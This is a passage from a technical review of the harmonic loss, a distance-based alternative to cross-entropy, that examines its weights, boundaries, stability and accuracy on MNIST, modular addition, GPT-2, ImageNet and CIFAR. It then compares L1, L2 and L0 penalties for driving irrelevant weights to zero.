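| The dark middle of a 0 | About 0 for the digit 0 | Yes |

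The last row matters most to someone reading the weights. The prototype for 0 has a weight near zero in the middle of the image, yet that pixel is still relevant, because a bright stroke there is strong evidence that the digit is not a 0. A reader can find relevant pixels by comparing prototypes. If two prototypes have the same value at a pixel, that pixel adds the same amount to both squared distances and can't change which prototype is nearer.

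It can still change the probabilities. Suppose that, without the smudge, the squared distances to the two closest digits are 40 and 60. With n = 28, the odds between them are about 290 to 1. If all the border weights are zero, a smudge that lights up 400 border pixels adds 400 to both squared distances, and the odds fall to 1.9 to 1. The harmonic classifier still picks the right digit but gives it a much lower probability. In a cross-entropy layer, border weights of zero would remove the smudge's effect entirely.

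### Finite weights and scale invariance

A harmonic classifier reaches a probability of exactly 1 when the distance to the right prototype is zero, whereas a cross-entropy classifier would need an infinite score. In the two-point test by Baek and colleagues, the harmonic weights settled exactly on the two training points, (1, 1) and (−1, −1), while the cross-entropy weights had reached about (2.9, 3.3) and (−3.5, −3.4).

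Theorem 1 in the same paper states that, on linearly separable data, the harmonic loss has a minimum at finite weights and cross-entropy does not. The proof relies on scale invariance, meaning that multiplying every distance by the same factor leaves the probabilities unchanged. But this covers only a rescaling of the inputs and prototypes together. The two-pixel example, with the image at (0.6, 0.8), shows what happens otherwise:

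| Change | Probability of A | Probability of B | Probability of C |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.833 | 0.133 | 0.033 |
| Image and prototypes × 10 | 0.833 | 0.133 | 0.033 |
| Image × 10 | 0.361 | 0.336 | 0.303 |
| Prototypes × 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

Doubling only the prototypes puts B's exactly on the image, which changes the answer.

*Rethinking the Harmonic Loss via Non-Euclidean Distance Layers* restates the theorem and adds that it is enough to search among prototypes of total size 1, because their size makes no difference. But the paper also notes that, with Euclidean distance, this is true only when representations and prototypes are scaled together. The theorem keeps the training examples fixed, so this step fails.

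The same conclusion follows from considering what happens as the prototypes move off towards infinity. If one moves away faster than the others, the probability of its class falls to zero, and the loss on that class's examples grows without limit. If they all move away at the same rate, the differences between examples become too small to matter. Every example then gets the same probabilities, so the classifier does no better than guessing from how common each class is. Any arrangement that beats such guessing therefore has a lower loss than one with the prototypes very far away.

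The loss can still be above zero at its finite minimum, because handwritten 3s differ from one another and one prototype can't lie on all of them. A network with hidden layers can bring the loss closer to zero by giving all the 3s nearly the same representation. In such a network, the representations and prototypes can also grow together without changing the loss, so the loss alone doesn't determine their overall scale.

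Theorem 2 uses the finite weights to bound the share of new examples that the classifier gets wrong. Apart from constants and a small extra term, the bound is

R·‖W‖ ÷ (γ·√N)

R is an upper limit on the size of the examples, ‖W‖ is the overall size of the prototypes, and N is the number of training examples. The margin γ is how much nearer every training example must be to its own prototype than to any other. Baek and colleagues argue that a similar bound is meaningless for cross-entropy because its weights grow to infinity. But the corresponding margin for cross-entropy is the correct class's lead in score, which doubles on every example when the weights double, so the ratio of weight size to margin stays the same. The theorem therefore gives little reason to expect a harmonic classifier to do better on new data.

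### The boundaries are still straight

Expanding the squared distance gives

‖w_k − x‖² = ‖x‖² − 2·(w_k · x) + ‖w_k‖²

The term ‖x‖² is the same for every class, so the nearest prototype is the one with the largest value of

w_k · x − ‖w_k‖² ÷ 2

This is a dot product plus a fixed amount for each class, called a bias. The nearest-prototype rule is therefore a linear classifier whose biases depend on its weights. *Semantic Reinforced Attention Learning for Visual Place Recognition* (2021) uses the same expansion to turn a softmax over squared distances into an ordinary layer with biases. The harmonic loss gives different probabilities, but the boundaries between classes are still straight.

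Tying the biases to the weights barely restricts which boundaries a classifier can draw on MNIST. Adding the same picture to all ten prototypes changes their biases but not the differences between the prototypes. The picture has 784 adjustable pixels and only nine differences in bias have to be matched, so prototypes can reproduce the boundaries of practically any linear classifier for the ten digits. The almost equal accuracy of the two MNIST classifiers is therefore unsurprising.

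Baek and colleagues nevertheless list nonlinear separability as an advantage of the harmonic loss. Their evidence is an example with five points, each its own class: (0, 1), (0, −1), (1, 0), (−1, 0) and (0, 0). The harmonic layer fits all five almost perfectly, with weights equal to the points, while the cross-entropy layer fails on (0, 0).

But that layer has no bias. At (0, 0) every dot product is zero, so each class gets a probability of 0.2 whatever the weights are, and the average loss over the five points can't fall below 0.32. An ordinary cross-entropy layer with biases can solve the problem. For example, each outer class can have weights equal to 10 times its point and a bias of −5, while the middle class has weights and a bias of zero. The right class then gets a probability of 0.974 at the middle point and 0.993 at each outer one, and larger weights and biases would bring both closer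 to 1. The example therefore shows the value of a bias, which the harmonic layer has built in.

### Prototypes and suppressors

In the two-input suppressor example, x₁ is the label plus noise and x₂ is the same noise. The class centres are (1, 0) and (−1, 0), which differ only in x₁. If the prototypes stayed at these centres, the classifier would use only x₁ and be right 84.1% of the time.

Perfect accuracy requires a boundary along x₁ = x₂, so the prototypes must differ by equal and opposite amounts on x₁ and x₂. Prototypes at (0.5, −0.5) and (−0.5, 0.5) give this boundary. They are no longer class centres, because x₂ averages 0 in both classes and −0.5 is not a typical value of it.

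With exponent n = 2 and prototypes placed symmetrically about the origin, the average harmonic loss is lowest when the prototypes are at about (1.10, −0.48) and (−1.10, 0.48). This classifier is right about 96% of the time. As n grows, the accuracy of the lowest-loss arrangement approaches 100%.

The example also shows how inaccurate Theorem 3 can be. In every example of the +1 class, x₁ − x₂ is exactly 1, so it must also be 1 for any average of those examples. For the prototype, it is about 1.58, because the other class has pushed the prototype off the line that contains all the +1 examples.

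Baek and colleagues expect cross-entropy to be better for tasks that depend on finding a linear boundary, and this is such a task. When an input cancels noise, weights at the class centres don't give the best boundary.

### Earlier prototype methods

Classifiers based on prototypes are much older than the harmonic loss. The simplest, the nearest-class-mean classifier, uses the average of each class as its prototype and picks the class whose prototype is nearest to the input. In the late 1980s Teuvo Kohonen introduced learning vector quantization, which moves the prototypes during training. Nova and Estévez (2015), in *A Review of Learning Vector Quantization Classifiers*, describe a popular version that moves the nearest prototype of the right class towards an example and the nearest prototype of a wrong class away from it, but only if the example is close to the boundary between the two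 classes.

A later version, robust soft learning vector quantization, replaces this rule with probabilities and updates all the prototypes at once. With one prototype per class, its steps are

right class: move by (learning rate ÷ σ²)·(1 − p)·(x − w)

other classes: move by −(learning rate ÷ σ²)·p·(x − w)

where σ is a fixed width. The harmonic step has the same form, with n ÷ d² in place of 1 ÷ σ². What is new in the update is that its strength depends on the distance to the prototype. *Discriminative Probabilistic Prototype Learning* (2012) likewise describes the gradient steps of its own probabilistic model as a relaxed form of learning vector quantization.

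The power-law probabilities also have a precedent in inverse distance weighting, which weights each point by a negative power of its distance, so that nearer points have more influence. Baek and colleagues write that they finished their project before learning that McCarter (2023) had explored a similar idea as a form of attention, the operation transformers use to combine information from different words.

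The older literature also has a remedy for the confusion between typical values and relevance. Some versions of learning vector quantization give each input its own relevance factor, λ_j:

distance = λ₁(x_1 − w_1)² + λ₂(x_2 − w_2)² + …

The prototype then holds the typical value of each input, and λ_j sets how much input j counts. When the classifier gets an example right, a training step lowers λ_j if both prototypes are equally far from the example on input j, as happens with noise. *Complex-valued embeddings of generic proximity data* (2020) calls this kind of relevance learning a major improvement.

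Keeping weights off irrelevant inputs does not always raise accuracy. In tests by Nova and Estévez, adding relevance factors to one method reduced the error from 12% to 9% when classifying small regions of outdoor photographs, but increased it when classifying handwritten digits. Even for the photographs, they removed three constant inputs by hand before training.

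## Does the harmonic loss keep accuracy and train stably?

In most published tests, networks trained with the harmonic loss were about as accurate as those trained with cross-entropy, and sometimes more accurate. The main exceptions were small networks trained on difficult image sets, one of which lost more than half its accuracy. Few of these tests show whether the loss keeps weights off irrelevant inputs, because they measure accuracy or how a network's representations are arranged, and seldom measure individual weights.

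### The evidence from MNIST

The MNIST weight pictures are the only direct evidence about weights on irrelevant inputs. Baek and colleagues did not count the zero weights, and they report no MNIST run that uses cross-entropy with weight decay. They give one accuracy for each loss, and the two differ by one test image, which is less than one would expect between two runs with different random starts.

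The clean border may be specific to networks with one layer. In a deeper network, the harmonic loss replaces only the last layer, and the first layer still multiplies pixels by weights in the usual way. For a first-layer weight on pixel j,

slope = x_j × (rate at which the loss changes with the neuron's total input)

If the pixel is always 0, this slope is 0 whatever the loss is, and the weight keeps its random starting value. The harmonic layer could clear the border in the one-layer classifier because it compares its prototypes directly with the pixels. A deeper harmonic network would still need weight decay or another penalty to do the same.

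### Five small tasks

Baek and colleagues also trained networks on five tasks with exact rules:

- find the fourth corner of a parallelogram on a 5-by-5 grid
- add two numbers modulo 31
- decide whether two numbers below 40 leave the same remainder when divided by 5
- name a parent, grandparent or sibling in a family tree of 127 members
- combine two reorderings of four objects

For each task, the experiments used a simple network with two hidden layers and a small transformer, with both losses and 20 random starts. The harmonic exponent n was 1, and all networks had a weight decay of 0.01. Training took 7,000 passes through the training data for the simple networks and 10,000 for the transformers.

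These networks turn each number or object into an embedding, a list of 16 numbers that training adjusts. The table gives the average share of the embeddings' spread that two directions cover, calculated from the values for the individual runs:

| Task | Simple network, cross-entropy | Simple network, harmonic | Transformer, cross-entropy | Transformer, harmonic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parallelogram | 90% | 100% | 76% | 100% |
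| Addition modulo 31 | 47% | 87% | 60% | 69% |
| Same remainder | 95% | 78% | 91% | 92% |
| Family tree | 29% | 51% | 25% | 40% |

The result is clearest on the parallelogram task, where the harmonic networks laid out the 25 grid points in a flat grid in nearly every run, while the cross-entropy networks kept some variation in other directions.

The harmonic loss did worse by this measure on the remainder task, at least in the simple network, but that isn't necessarily a fault. Even a perfectly tidy solution could score only 50%, because five tight groups that are all equally far apart need four dimensions, and two directions can cover only half of the spread.

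Results for the reorderings were mixed. In the ten runs in the paper's main figure, the simple harmonic network averaged 42% and the cross-entropy network 38%. But the harmonic network's value was lower in six of the ten, and a few very high values raised its average.

Baek and colleagues also varied the share of the data used for training. Depending on the task, the harmonic networks needed either about as much data as the cross-entropy networks or much less, and the difference was largest on the parallelogram task. The comparison across all five tasks used only one random start.

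### Modular addition and grokking

Modular addition is the task on which cross-entropy networks are best known for grokking, or delayed success on new data. It is also the one task for which Baek and colleagues compare the harmonic loss with strong weight decay:

| Loss | Weight decay | Result on new examples | Spread covered by two directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 0 | Often fails | 26% |
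| Cross-entropy | 0.5 | Succeeds after a long delay | 58% |
| Harmonic | 0 | Succeeds quickly | 100% |

Weight decay at this strength helped, but it didn't reproduce the effect of the harmonic loss. The percentages come from one example run in each setting, and the paper shows no weight decay strengths between 0 and 0.5 for this comparison. The paper's claim of a circle in "almost all runs" is too strong, because in six of the 20 runs in the main experiment the simple harmonic network did not form a flat circle, and two directions covered only 51% to 61% of the spread.

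To measure the delay, Baek and colleagues recorded when each network stayed above 90% accuracy for 20 consecutive passes through the data, first on training examples and then on new ones. Most harmonic runs reached the two marks at nearly the same time. According to the July 2025 version of the paper, the plot leaves out runs that never reached 90%, so it doesn't show how often networks failed, which matters just as much for stability.

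A separate research group repeated the main result in *Rethinking the Harmonic Loss via Non-Euclidean Distance Layers*. The cross-entropy networks again showed a long delay, and two directions covered about 20% to 30% of the spread. The harmonic network learned without a delay and arranged the numbers in a circle that covered nearly all of the spread. Several other distances gave the same result, so it doesn't depend on straight-line distance.

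### Distance, normalisation and the exponent

The harmonic loss makes two changes to cross-entropy. It uses distances as scores and replaces the exponential with a power. Baek and colleagues also tested each change separately in the simple network. On the parallelogram task, either change alone produced the flat grid. On modular addition, either change alone improved the circle, but both were needed to bring the share covered by two directions close to 100%.

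Combining distances with an exponential is an older idea. *Robust Classification with Convolutional Prototype Learning* (2018) gives each prototype a probability proportional to

exp(−γ × squared distance)

where γ is a fixed number that controls how sharply probability falls, and a class can have several prototypes. The paper reports faster convergence than with two alternative prototype losses, because every training step moves all the prototypes.

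The exponential again lets the network lower its loss just by scaling up all its representations and prototypes, which doesn't work with the power. Suppose the right prototype is at distance 1 and a wrong one at distance 2. With the exponential of minus the distance, the odds in favor of the right one are 2.7 to 1, and doubling all the representations and prototypes raises them to 7.4 to 1. With the power and n = 1, the odds are 2 to 1 before and after the doubling.

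Baek and colleagues varied the exponent from 1 to 10, with four runs for each setting and type of network. The flat grid of the parallelogram task changed little. On modular addition, results depended more on the random start for the transformer than for the simple network.

A small exponent n may help make the geometry exact. With 31 classes and all the wrong prototypes equally far away, a probability of 99% requires the wrong prototypes to be 2,970 times as far away as the right one if n = 1, but only 2.2 times as far if n = 10. The network can therefore keep lowering its loss with n = 1 until the representations lie almost exactly on their prototypes, whereas with n = 10 the loss is close to zero long before that.

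The same requirement could be a disadvantage when examples of the same class differ a lot. The sweep doesn't test this, because both of its tasks have exact rules. Baek and colleagues don't report the exponent they used for MNIST or for their larger image test.

### GPT-2 and ImageNet

In a larger test, Baek and colleagues trained GPT-2 small with each loss on OpenWebText, a collection of web pages. Each network trained for 10,000 steps on about 4.9 billion tokens. The final loss on unseen text was 3.146 with the harmonic loss and 3.159 with cross-entropy. These correspond to perplexities of 23.2 and 23.5, where perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely tokens the model is choosing among.

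The harmonic model's peak learning rate was 0.006, ten times the cross-entropy model's, and it reached that peak in half as many steps. Both models used Adam, which divides each slope by its recent typical size, so the harmonic model's weights moved roughly ten times as far per step. Baek and colleagues acknowledge that its faster early progress was partly due to the learning rate. Such a high rate might not suit cross-entropy, but they report no runs that show how much they tuned each loss. They also report only one run per loss, and a gap of 0.013 is small enough to come from any of these differences. The result does show that a harmonic language model can match a standard one at this size and train without trouble at a high learning rate.

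To study the arrangement of the words, they looked at pairs with the same relation, such as jump–jumped and fasten–fastened. If the relation is always the same step in space, the four words form a parallelogram. Their error measure, after projecting each word onto the two main directions, is

error = ‖E(jump) + E(fastened) − E(jumped) − E(fasten)‖ ÷ σ

where E is a word's position and σ is the typical size of all the positions. They computed this error for 10,000 sets of four words in each of 12 kinds of relation. The harmonic model had smaller errors in all 12. But the two main directions are only a small part of a 768-dimensional space, and the errors may look different in the rest.

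Halfway through the network, the harmonic model had more parallelograms that were nearly perfect than the standard model, but also more that were very bad. Baek and colleagues write that they don't know whether this is "a feature or a bug". The harmonic model also tended to place the lowercase and capitalised forms of a word at nearly the same point, while the standard model kept them apart. That could make meaning easier to study but spelling harder.

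They then trained small classifiers to read facts out of the two models' activations. One had to tell whether a film review was positive (SST-2) and the other whether a sentence was grammatical (CoLA). The scores are F1, which combines how many positive cases a classifier finds with how often its positive answers are right:

| Task and layer | Cross-entropy | Harmonic |
|---|---|---|
| Reviews, layer 0 | 76.2 ± 1.5 | 77.9 ± 1.1 |
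| Grammar, layer 0 | 73.9 ± 1.0 | 74.3 ± 1.0 |
| Reviews, layer 6 | 79.9 ± 1.3 | 79.9 ± 1.7 |
| Grammar, layer 6 | 78.2 ± 1.7 | 77.1 ± 4.2 |

All four pairs of ranges overlap. The harmonic model kept about as much of this information as the standard one, but the information was not noticeably easier to read out.

The largest image test used ResNet-50, a standard 50-layer image network, and ImageNet, a collection of more than a million photographs in 1,000 classes. The harmonic network classified 75.08% of the 50,000 validation images correctly, compared with 74.17% for the cross-entropy network. With that many images, chance in which ones were selected is unlikely to explain the 0.91-point gap, but differences in training could.

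Baek and colleagues also list a published result in which ResNet-50 reached 77.6% accuracy with cross-entropy, 3.4 points above their own cross-entropy network and 2.5 above their harmonic one. Their training recipe was evidently not the best for cross-entropy, and it may not have been the best for the harmonic loss either. It is therefore unclear from these numbers which loss would be more accurate if both were well tuned.

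### Nine ways to measure distance

*Rethinking the Harmonic Loss via Non-Euclidean Distance Layers* tests the harmonic loss much more widely. It replaces the straight-line distance between a representation h and a prototype w with eight alternatives, some of them in several versions:

| Distance | Definition |
|---|---|
| Euclidean | Square root of the sum of squared differences |
| Manhattan | Sum of the absolute differences |
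| Chebyshev | Largest absolute difference |
| Minkowski | Sum of absolute differences to the power p, then the p-th root |
| Cosine | 1 minus the cosine of the angle between h and w |
| Bray–Curtis | Sum of absolute differences ÷ sum of all absolute values in h and w |
| Canberra | The same kind of ratio, taken for each position and then added up |
| Hamming | Share of positions that differ, smoothed so that it has a slope |
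| Mahalanobis | Euclidean distance after rescaling for the spread and correlation of the data |

The image networks were a network with two hidden layers, a small convolutional network (which detects local patterns), ResNet-50, and the vision transformer PVT. The image datasets were MNIST, CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 (100 classes), a set of Marathi sign language photographs, and TinyImageNet (200 classes).

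The paper's main figures rescale every score, so the appendix tables are more informative. They give these test accuracies, in percent. The cosine column has the better of two versions, and a dash marks a distance that the table leaves out because others did better:

| Images and network | Cross-entropy | Euclidean | Cosine | Bray–Curtis | Mahalanobis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, simple | 97.6 | 98.0 | 97.8 | – | 97.7 |
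| CIFAR-10, simple | 54.0 | 48.7 | – | 52.2 | 50.9 |
| CIFAR-10, convolutional | 62.8 | 65.0 | 65.8 | 66.0 | 66.4 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-50 | 84.3 | 91.9 | 92.6 | 91.9 | – |
| CIFAR-100, simple | 26.2 | 11.9 | 12.4 | 22.6 | 18.3 |
| CIFAR-100, convolutional | 38.0 | 24.1 | 26.0 | 32.3 | 29.3 |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-50 | 69.8 | 70.6 | 73.6 | 65.5 | 62.7 |
| CIFAR-100, PVT | 39.9 | 28.6 | – | – | – |

Cosine distance gave the highest accuracy with ResNet-50 on both CIFAR sets. But on CIFAR-100, every harmonic loss in the table was less accurate than cross-entropy in the two smaller networks. The paper's text ranks cosine at or near the top for the convolutional network on CIFAR-100, but its table puts cosine 12 points below the top.

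The exponent n may explain part of this pattern. The paper fixed it at 1 for all distances so that only the geometry would vary. At that setting, with 100 classes and all the wrong prototypes equally far away, the right prototype must be 99 times nearer to get a probability of one half. A large network can cluster the examples of a class that tightly, but a small one probably can't. The rule of thumb from Baek and colleagues allows an exponent of up to 16 for the simple network's 256-number representations. Nobody has reported these experiments with a larger n, so the accuracy losses on CIFAR-100 may come from the choice of exponent rather than the harmonic loss itself.

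The large gain on CIFAR-10 is also somewhat suspect. In 2017, Soudry and colleagues trained an image network with plain cross-entropy, and it got 91.1% of CIFAR-10 test images right, so 84.3% is low for ResNet-50. One possible cause is the stopping rule. Training ended after 15 passes without improvement, but the learning rate first dropped after 30 passes, so a run could end before the drop that would have helped it.

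Two other changes to cross-entropy gave most of cosine's gain without using prototypes. In a second set of runs on CIFAR-100 with ResNet-50, accuracy was 70.1% with plain cross-entropy and 73.8% with cosine. Focal loss, which keeps the ordinary dot-product layer but gives less weight to examples that the network already classifies confidently, reached 73.5%. Label smoothing, which sets the target for the right class slightly below 1, reached 72.6%.

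Across 16 combinations of image dataset and network, the main cosine version was more accurate than Euclidean distance by a median of 0.16 percentage points, which is well within chance variation. The basic Mahalanobis version was less accurate by a median of 65 points. The paper marks many of the drops in accuracy as significant, but none remains significant at the 5% level after its own correction for testing 17 distances.

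The paper measures readability by how few directions hold most of the spread, and some distances changed this number a great deal. With Chebyshev distance and ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10, a single direction held at least 90% of the spread, and accuracy was 90.5%. But Bray–Curtis distance also needed only one direction in the simple network on CIFAR-100, where accuracy was 23%. Concentrating the spread in one direction evidently doesn't make a network accurate, and it's unclear how it would help someone interpret a network with 100 classes.

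None of these experiments looks at weights on irrelevant inputs. The prototypes sit behind at least one hidden layer, so they can't be plotted as pictures. In a one-layer classifier, cosine distance should also shrink the weights on always-black pixels. If the input x_j is 0, then

rate of change of the cosine with w_j = −(cosine × w_j) ÷ ‖w‖²

so a smaller border weight brings the prototype closer in angle to every image with which it has a positive cosine. As with Euclidean distance, images of the right digit would shrink the weight and images of other digits would enlarge it. Testing this on MNIST would be cheap.

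### Why the exponent affects stability

The slope formula suggests when training should settle down. As the previous section derived, an example pulls the right prototype with strength n(1 − p) ÷ d, where p is its probability and d its distance. When d is small, 1 − p is approximately S·dⁿ, where S is the sum of the wrong prototypes' distances, each to the power −n. The pull is therefore about

n · S · dⁿ⁻¹

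The last factor decides what happens as the example reaches its prototype. With n above 1 the pull fades to zero, with n = 1 it stays finite, and with n below 1 it grows without limit. With one wrong prototype at distance 1, the exact values are:

| Distance to the right prototype | n = 0.5 | n = 1 | n = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.2 | 0.91 | 0.20 |
| 0.01 | 4.5 | 0.99 | 0.02 |
| 0.001 | 15.3 | 1.00 | 0.002 |

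With n = 1, the pull keeps nearly its full strength until the prototype reaches the example, then reverses direction. A prototype that moves in fixed-size steps will therefore overshoot the example and hop back and forth across it. Lowering the learning rate over time makes the hops smaller. Exponents below 1 are best avoided, and Baek and colleagues tested none.

A larger exponent doesn't remove every source of instability. If an example lies at a very small distance d from a wrong prototype, p for that prototype is nearly 1 and the push is about n ÷ d, which is 2,800 when n = 28 and d = 0.01. Mislabelled examples or overlapping classes could cause this.

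In language, the same few words can be continued in several reasonable ways. If a representation sat exactly on one token's prototype, the other tokens would get almost no probability, and the loss would be very large whenever one of them came next. A language model's representations should therefore usually stay some distance from every prototype. The behaviour at zero distance matters more for tasks like modular addition, where each question has one right answer.

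Programs can limit the extreme slopes by adding a small number to each distance. The distance layer that mthorrell copied adds 0.000001 to the squared distance, which keeps the slope due to a wrong prototype below 2,000 at the default setting. It also divides all the squared distances by the smallest one, so that raising them to a negative power can't produce a number too large for the computer. mthorrell's script is meant to compare the harmonic loss with an ordinary loss on MNIST using decision trees, but it includes no results.

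Rounding is another risk. The copied layer computes the squared distance as

‖w‖² + ‖x‖² − 2(w · x)

which subtracts large numbers to get a small one. The language experiments in *Rethinking the Harmonic Loss via Non-Euclidean Distance Layers* used bfloat16, a compact number format that represents values near 100 only in steps of 0.5. If a program did this whole calculation in bfloat16, a true squared distance of 0.01 could come out as zero or even as a negative number.

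### Stability in language models

The language experiments in *Rethinking the Harmonic Loss via Non-Euclidean Distance Layers* cover four transformers trained on OpenWebText for 10,000 steps: a GPT model with 124 million weights, a BERT model (which fills in missing words) with 110 million, a Qwen-style model with 494 million, and a larger GPT model with about 2 billion. The appendix describes their output layers as a softmax over negative distances, so they use the exponential and lack the scale invariance of the original harmonic loss.

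This creates a difficulty for cosine distance that the paper doesn't discuss. Cosine distance lies between 0 and 2, so an unscaled softmax can make one token at most e², or 7.4, times as likely as another. With 50,304 tokens, no token could have a probability above about 0.015%, and the loss could never fall below 8.8. The cosine layers must therefore have rescaled their scores. The paper mentions temperatures, which do this, and a logarithmic alternative, but its tables of language settings list neither. Anyone repeating the cosine result would have to find these settings first.

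To measure stability, the paper tracks the overall size (L2 norm) of the gradient over a stretch of training, for example 500 steps:

gradient stability = 1 − (variance of the size with the new loss ÷ variance of the size with cross-entropy)

A value of zero means the gradient's size varies as much as with cross-entropy, and a positive value means it varies less. By this measure, cosine distance was more stable than cross-entropy in BERT and GPT, with low or competitive perplexity. In the Qwen-style model, Euclidean distance was the most stable and Minkowski distance had the best perplexity, but the paper concludes that no loss offered a satisfactory balance. These results appear only as plots.

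One weakness of the measure is that it depends on the scale of the gradient. Suppose the gradient's size alternates between 4 and 6 with cross-entropy and between 0.4 and 0.6 with another loss. Both vary by 20% around their average, and Adam would take nearly the same steps with either. Yet the variances are 1 and 0.01, which gives the second loss a stability of 0.99. Dividing the standard deviation by the average size would remove the dependence on scale. Counting sudden spikes in the loss would be an even more direct measure.

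The language experiments used Minkowski distance with p = 2, which is identical to Euclidean distance, so any difference between their results must come from chance or from how the program computes them. In the Qwen-style model, the two came first on different measures, so differences of that size between other distances may not mean much either.

The paper's main text describes less stable training with Mahalanobis distance on the hardest image sets, but its appendix reports a smooth fall in the loss with no instability. Instability is plausible because Mahalanobis distance divides by the spread in each direction, so a direction with a standard deviation of 0.01 counts 100 times as much as one with a standard deviation of 1. ResNet-50 has 2,048 numbers in its final representation, and the batches contained at most 512 images. If the program estimated the spread from a single batch, at least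 1,537 directions would show no spread, and the calculation would fail without an added correction. The three versions in the paper handle this differently, which may be why one of them lost 65 points while another roughly matched Euclidean distance.

### Cost

Replacing the last layer has little effect on the total emissions from training most image networks. Across all the image experiments, total emissions for every distance were within about 8% of those for cross-entropy, but individual cases varied more. For ResNet-50 on CIFAR-100, *Rethinking the Harmonic Loss via Non-Euclidean Distance Layers* reports 88 grams of carbon dioxide with cross-entropy, 73 with cosine, 97 with Euclidean distance and 139 with Mahalanobis. Because training stopped when accuracy no longer improved, these totals depend on the number of training passes as well as the emissions from each pass.

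For language models, the main text and the appendix again disagree. According to the main text, cross-entropy typically caused the highest emissions. According to the appendix, every distance raised emissions per 1,000 steps, with cosine adding the least. Since all the models were set to train for 10,000 steps, higher emissions per step should also mean higher total emissions. The disagreement may come from a misread plot, because the main figure inverts emissions so that a larger area means lower emissions.

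The last layer is also a bigger part of a language model than the paper's description of it as lightweight suggests. In the GPT model, it contains 768 × 50,304 weights, or about 39 million of the model's 124 million. Euclidean and cosine distance need the same matrix multiplication as cross-entropy, plus the length of each vector, which adds little computation. Manhattan and Chebyshev distance can't use that multiplication. They need 39 million separate subtractions per token, which graphics processors handle much more slowly than matrix multiplication.

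## Can a penalty drive irrelevant weights to zero?

In a network with hidden layers, the harmonic loss leaves the first layer's weights on always-black pixels where they started. The usual remedy is much older and works with any task loss. It adds a charge for the weights themselves:

training objective = task loss + λ × (size of the weights)

The coefficient λ sets how strongly the training objective penalizes the size of the weights. Whether the unneeded weights reach exactly zero depends on how the penalty measures size and on whether training finds the minimum of the penalized objective.

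### Soft thresholding

Suppose a linear model predicts a number from two independent inputs, each with a variance of 1, and ordinary least squares gives them weights of 3 and 0.4. Moving a weight w away from its least-squares value a raises the task loss (half the mean squared error) by (w − a)² ÷ 2. An L1 penalty charges for the absolute value of each weight, so the objective for one weight is

(w − a)² ÷ 2 + λ|w|

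For positive w, the slope is w − a + λ, which is zero at w = a − λ. With λ = 0.5, the weight of 3 becomes 2.5. For the weight of 0.4, the formula gives −0.1, which isn't positive, so there is no minimum at any positive w. For negative w, the slope is w − 0.4 − 0.5, which is always negative, so the objective falls as w rises to 0. The minimum is therefore at exactly w = 0. Raising this weight from zero would reduce the task loss at a rate of 0.4 but increase the penalty at a rate of 0.5.

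For any a, the solution is

w = sign(a) × max(|a| − λ, 0)

This rule is called soft thresholding. Least squares with an L1 penalty is known as the lasso.

An L2 penalty, in the form that corresponds to weight decay, adds λw² ÷ 2 to the loss. The slope of the loss is then w − a + λw, which is zero at w = a ÷ (1 + λ), so the weights become 2 and 0.27. The penalty's own slope, λw, shrinks with the weight, so it never pushes a useful or slightly useful weight all the way to zero.

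An L0 penalty charges a flat λ for every nonzero weight, whatever its size. Keeping the first weight lowers the task loss by 3² ÷ 2 = 4.5, which is worth the charge of 0.5, while keeping the second lowers it by only 0.08. As Louizos, Welling and Kingma (2017), in *Learning Sparse Neural Networks through L0 Regularization*, point out, L0 doesn't shrink the weights it keeps. Between L0 and L1 are the ℓp penalties, which charge λ|w|^p with p between 0 and 1:

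| Penalty, with λ = 0.5 | Weight of 3 becomes | Weight of 0.4 becomes |
|---|---|---|
| L2 | 2 | 0.27 |
| L1 | 2.5 | 0 |
| ℓp with p = ½ | 2.85 | 0 |
| L0 | 3 | 0 |

An L1 penalty easily drives the weights on always-black pixels to zero. The gradient of the task loss with respect to these weights is zero, so each training step moves them toward zero by the learning rate times λ. In the 9,380-step MNIST run with a learning rate of 0.001, a λ of 0.004 would be enough to bring even the largest starting weight, 0.036, to zero.

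Noise inputs need a stronger penalty. If inputs and labels both have a variance of 1, λ must exceed the largest chance correlation between a noise input and the label. The penalty also shrinks the weights on useful, independent inputs by λ. Chance correlations get smaller as the training set grows, so with more data a smaller λ is enough and the useful weights shrink less.

### Undoing the shrinkage

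In the two-weight example, L1 raises the task loss by 0.205. Shrinking the useful weight accounts for 0.125 of this and dropping the small one for 0.08.

Shrinkage can also change a linear classifier's decisions, because L1 subtracts the same amount from each weight and so changes their ratios. With λ = 0.5, weights of 3 and 1 become 2.5 and 0.5, so the first is five times the second instead of three times, and the boundary tilts. Multiplying all the weights and biases by the same factor would leave the boundary in place.

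The standard remedy is to refit the model by keeping the zeros, removing the penalty and training the remaining weights again. In the example, this restores the first weight to 3 and leaves the second at 0. Lemhadri, Ruan and colleagues (2019) do this for neural networks in *LassoNet* by retraining from scratch on only the selected inputs, and report that retraining tends to improve results on test data.

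*Structured sparsification of hyperelastic physics-augmented neural networks* (2026) trains small networks to predict how elastic materials deform, first with an ℓp-type penalty and then without it. The second round improved the fit only slightly when the penalty was weak, but considerably when it was 100 times stronger. Refitting can't help, though, if the first round has removed something the network needs.

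### When L1 keeps the wrong inputs

Soft thresholding treats each weight separately only because the inputs are independent. When inputs are correlated, L1 can leave weight on an unneeded input however much data there is. Zhao and Yu (2006), in *On Model Selection Consistency of Lasso*, show this with three inputs. The first two are independent, and the third is mostly a mixture of them:

x₃ = ⅔x₁ + ⅔x₂ + ⅓ × noise

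y = 2x₁ + 3x₂ + other noise

The third input is redundant because, although it is related to y by itself, it adds nothing once x₁ and x₂ are known. Yet one unit of weight on x₃ can replace two thirds of a unit on each of the others, which lowers the L1 penalty by a third of a unit. Using x₃ also adds its noise, but for a small weight the added error is proportional to the square of the weight, so it is smaller than the reduction in the penalty.

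With unlimited data and a small λ, the solution is

w₁ = 2 − 3λ, w₂ = 3 − 3λ, w₃ = 3λ

If λ is 0.1, the weights on x₁, x₂ and x₃ are 1.7, 2.7 and 0.3. If λ is 0.5, they are 0.5, 1.5 and 1.5, so x₃, which isn't needed, has three times the weight of x₁, which is. Increasing λ further removes x₁ first, then x₂, then x₃, so no penalty strength keeps only x₁ and x₂.

If the true weights are −2 and 3 instead, L1 gives x₃ a weight of exactly zero. Putting weight on x₃ would bring one of the other weights closer to zero but push the other farther away, so nothing would offset the penalty on x₃'s own weight.

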